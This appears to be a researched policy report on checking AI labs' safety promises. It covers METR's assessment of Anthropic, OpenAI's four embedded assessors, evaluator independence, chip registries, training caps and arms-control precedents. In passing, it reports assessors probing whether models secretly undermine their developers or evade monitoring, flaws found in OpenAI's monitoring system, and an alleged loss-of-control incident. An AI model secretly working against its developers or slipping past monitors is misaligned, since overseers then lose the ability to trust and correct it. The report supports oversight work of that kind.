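METR's measure is too rough to verify a small slowdown. If Anthropic cut its pace by a fifth, from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.5, the new rate would still fall within METR's interval. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.

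A short hold would be even harder to detect from test scores. Evaluators would do better to check a 14-day hold by looking at which jobs ran on the lab's chips and who used the new model.

METR also checked one of Anthropic's judgments about itself in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

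This partly fixes a weakness of earlier safety promises, which left each lab to decide whether it had crossed its own thresholds. But Anthropic still decides how to respond to METR's opinion.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. All four agreements deal with how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect bad behaviour.

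| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch it | OpenAI decides which employees it can speak to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor its models | OpenAI agreed to a narrower study than METR had proposed |
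| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI describes the assessors' access as deep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

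In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves credit for letting them in, but that the agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, which calls for outside audits, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to an easier promise, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

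Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. Apollo, another assessor, has a team of six there for four months. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

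The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. OpenAI may also have more to fear from open access, because California sued it the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI is slowing down. METR comes closest, because it will sample checkpoints and other records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run to look for misbehaviour, and could learn something about the speed of progress as it does so. Apollo will study how OpenAI uses unreleased models, but only to see whether the models try to undermine their overseers. Transluce's agreement rules out publishing results about internal-only models, which rivals can't test themselves.

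### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Both labs chose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see valuable secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out a critic.

The nonprofits don't depend on the labs for money. METR's *Featured Research* says METR accepts no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

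Goodfire has closer business ties to OpenAI. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival would have little reason to accept Goodfire's word that OpenAI was keeping a promise.

An unpaid evaluator still needs the lab to invite it back, so it has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record at Anthropic is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

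Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets, Reuters reported in October. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access.

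OpenAI's terms have moved towards that proposal. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal that OpenAI had redacted anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the November agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

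Staff interviews remain a weak point. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee revealed a secret training run, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined. Employees may also be afraid to speak. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of self-policing.

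### Sharing findings without sharing secrets

Rivals get no private report under any of these arrangements, so they can learn only what evaluators publish. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's study of Anthropic was public, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check, but says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other labs how to go faster.

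This is a good reason to hide the causes of the speed-up, but a rival checking a promise mainly needs to know how fast a lab is moving. METR published its estimate of 1.9 without revealing which research methods had produced the speed-up.

Evaluators could reveal even less by answering a few questions that the labs had agreed on in advance:

- Does the lab have any model, released or not, above the agreed capability level?
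- Did it keep capability research within the agreed share of its computing power this month?
- Did anyone use a new model for forbidden research during a hold?

If evaluators gave only yes-or-no answers, they would reveal little about a lab's methods. Rivals also wouldn't learn exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which matters because labs in Armstrong's model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But competition law could be an obstacle, as Felstead warned it could be for labs that share an auditor.

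Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given the evaluator METR access to their best internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report itself. The report covered the danger from AI agents inside the companies, but a report on the pace of development could work in the same way.

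Rivals would still have to trust an evaluator whose evidence they couldn't see. METR tries to make that easier by describing what kinds of evidence a lab has removed. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. A rival could get more assurance by choosing a second evaluator to read the same unredacted evidence under a confidentiality agreement. Labs might resist this because they already worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

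Even a trusted evaluator can vouch only for what it has seen. METR knew Anthropic's unreleased models by codenames the company had supplied, and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems during the study. To rule out a hidden project, evaluators would have to account for nearly all of a lab's computing power, including chips it rents elsewhere. Gan's common rule, for example, limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power. If evaluators could trace 95% of a lab's computing power, the untraced 5% would be more than 80 times that limit.

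## Can limits on training be checked across companies and countries?

Outsiders can already find most very large data centres, but they can't yet reliably check what the chips inside are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, judges that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. An evaluator inside a lab can miss a project that runs on chips elsewhere, so a limit on training also needs checks on the chips themselves.

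### Why inspectors would count chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical and expensive, and a frontier lab needs a great many of them.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors who wanted to track new chips could start with a handful of factories.

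A large training run also needs a large site. Suppose a lab trains a model with 5×10^26 arithmetic operations on 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed. The run takes

5×10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25×10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. Nvidia's H100 chip has roughly this speed, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. The site would therefore draw about 100 megawatts for nearly five months.

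Yet this run would use only a tiny share of the world's AI computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If those chips are all about equally fast, the run would use 0.2% of their yearly capacity. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the chips, the remaining 1% would be enough for five such runs a year.

### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

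If better algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, a cap of 5×10^26 operations will allow three times as much effective training after one year and nine times as much after two. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep the effective limit constant.

A lower cap is also harder to check. Training that needs 100,000 chips for 145 days now would need about 33,000 chips after a year and 11,000 after two. Soon after that, it would fit into a site too small to detect by satellite, and faster chips would shrink the site further.

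Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that set hard caps on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three of these caps, assuming the same chips as before.

| Chips at the site | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
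| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |

Only a huge site could exceed the highest cap in a useful amount of time, so inspectors would have few places to watch. But that cap is about as large as the training runs behind today's frontier models, so it would barely restrict labs at first. The lowest cap would stop frontier training altogether, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month.

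A cap on training can also miss research that existing models do, because running a model isn't training it. A lab that had reached the cap could use thousands of copies of its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. If the copies found a way to make training three times as efficient, the lab could build a much stronger model without exceeding the cap.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a proposal to slow down the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can't easily train a model together. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before anyone updates its weights, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the updates could become a small fraction of the computing. The attempts don't need such fast connections, so the restriction might not slow this kind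 of training much.

A treaty could instead cover every large use of computing power, whether or not it counts as training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes roughly this approach and considers how to verify any use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Such a treaty would cover automated research, but inspectors would also have to look at the computing that serves customers. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would be even harder to check from outside, because inspectors would have to know what researchers were using a model for.

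### What each method can confirm

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks. Inspectors have to establish that a data centre did the work its owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the data centre did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so all four have to be strong.

A chip registry would record each new chip from the factory to the data centre. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is about ten times as many as the example training run needs, though nothing suggests one owner has them all.

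Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used. In the strictest proposals, countries would move all their AI chips into monitored sites with resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work, because inspectors could shut down a whole site if necessary. But they consider only whether it is technically possible, and a government that uses the same chips for military work would probably refuse.

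Satellites can spot large data centres without anyone's permission. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. Four misses are too few to establish the size below which detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that no one can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site at the top of that range could complete the example run.

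Electricity records can support the satellite images, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory or a bitcoin mine. The power company also has to cooperate, so the method is more useful within a country than between rival countries.

None of these methods shows what a known site is computing. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check this, and later work builds on it. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights during training, and the developer would keep records of the run. Inspectors could then repeat part of the training to see whether it produced the same weights.

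Inspectors would see a lab's most valuable secrets. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues suggest that a data centre could produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that would expose any later change to the data without revealing its contents. The data centre's owner would later send the data to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded together. Computers there would check whether the data matched the codes and followed the rules, and the other country would learn only the result.

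The codes could come from security features in the chips or from devices attached to the network. Some leading chips already have features that could help, but adding new ones would take years. A rival would also have to trust the chip's maker, because inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design, build and install network devices much faster, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that a determined state could get around both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress. Testing whether a device can withstand a hostile government is likely to take longer than building it.

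Power meters inside a data centre could help inspectors compare the work its owner declared with the total its chips could have done. The meters would have to be precise, because if the comparison could be wrong by 10% at a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could hide as much computing as a secret site with 10,000 chips could do.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a large training run involves many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues think a full programme of either kind could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to base an agreement on. They seem right about countries that severely punish people who reveal secrets, though such evidence could still help when combined with other methods.

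If each of six independent methods had a 40% chance of catching a breach, together they would have a 95% chance. But some methods can fail at the same time. For example, devices in declared data centres can't detect work in an undeclared one. If only three of the six methods still applied there, the chance would fall to 78%.

The table gives a rough comparison.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
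|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips | Partial data already exist | Low |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has and whether they are running | Possible now if the owner agrees | High |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Works now for large sites | Low |
| Electricity records | That a site draws a lot of power | Works now if the power company cooperates | Moderate |
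| Workload records | What the chips computed | Needs more research | High unless codes protect secrets |
| Reporting built into chips | What the chips computed | Some features exist, but new ones would take years | High unless the design protects secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whether staff know of a breach | Could start now, with uncertain results | Moderate to high |

A government can check companies in its own country much more easily than it can check a foreign rival. It can order power companies and cloud providers to hand over their records, and it can inspect sites without needing a treaty. The United States could therefore enforce a common rule among American labs well before it could verify that China was following one.

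### How much checking would an agreement need?

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower that both pause development. In his main example, each country values a pause that both keep at 2.5, a race at 1, and a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time at 3.2. If the rival detects the advance in time, it starts racing again. When the chance of timely detection is q, cheating is worth

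3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3.2 − 2.2q.

Cheating is no better than keeping to the pause once q reaches about 32%. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so this much monitoring is enough only if both governments weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which in the example would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

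The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up by cheating, so inspectors have to find a breach sooner, which takes more monitoring. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The table shows how this limit moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
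|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries do equal safety research, which inspectors verify | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

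The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause by the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than any of these limits. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would help, since the time a follower needs to catch up shrinks only because computing power grows. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include limits on chip production.

The limit depends heavily on the countries' payoffs, which Gan chose. When he uses the risks from his simulations, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than start racing again, so the threat to race is not credible and doesn't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after six months of safety research, but the agreement lasts only until the tenth month. When the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the threat is credible from the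 start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately unless monitoring gets cheaper.

He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman, whose work he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can make a country less secure. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if they took few resources.

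### One treaty with inspectors and one without

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This was the first time the superpowers had agreed to extensive on-site inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). A country can therefore accept much larger cuts than its rival, which matters for AI because the United States has far more chips than China.

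The treaty also let each side keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Federation of American Scientists describes groups of up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, who checked vehicles as they left. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the Americans had insisted on this because Votkinsk had produced the banned SS-20 missile and still produced the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it.

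The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no formal verification. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Without inspections, the Soviet Union ran much less risk of being caught, although inspectors might not have found the whole programme, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons.

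The missile treaty didn't last, even though it had included inspections. The inspections ended in 2001, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that the United States was raising concerns about Russian violations by 2013 at the latest. Russia denied violating the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the treaty's commission discussed the dispute in November 2016 without making progress. The United States withdrew in 2019. An AI treaty would similarly need both inspectors and a way to settle disputes about what they found.

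Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles, and only a few factories make the chips. But like a biological laboratory, the same chip can be used for permitted or banned work, such as serving customers or training a banned model. Missiles had to leave the Votkinsk plant through a gate, and inspectors could examine them without learning how to build one. A trained model, however, is a file that someone can copy, and checking how a lab made it may expose the lab's methods.

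The missile treaty's definitions also stayed useful for decades, because advances in engineering don't change the range of an existing missile. A limit on training has to change as algorithms improve, so the countries would have to renegotiate it regularly or let a joint body adjust it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China called them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November.

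On about 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as hoping the countries would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they were still establishing the incident channel. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he planned to take the talks further in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi for the third time that year.

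After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of work, rules on data centres may be practical to verify, but rules on AI weapons will still be difficult to verify.

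By the start of December, neither government had announced a limit on training, a count of chips or a plan for inspections. Sharing knowledge about risks needs much less verification, and Harack and colleagues think countries can share it now if they accept that the other side might misuse what it learns. The incident channel could also be useful in a later agreement, because a country that saw something suspicious could ask for an explanation before resuming the race.

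A treaty on training would require a large change in American policy. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it".
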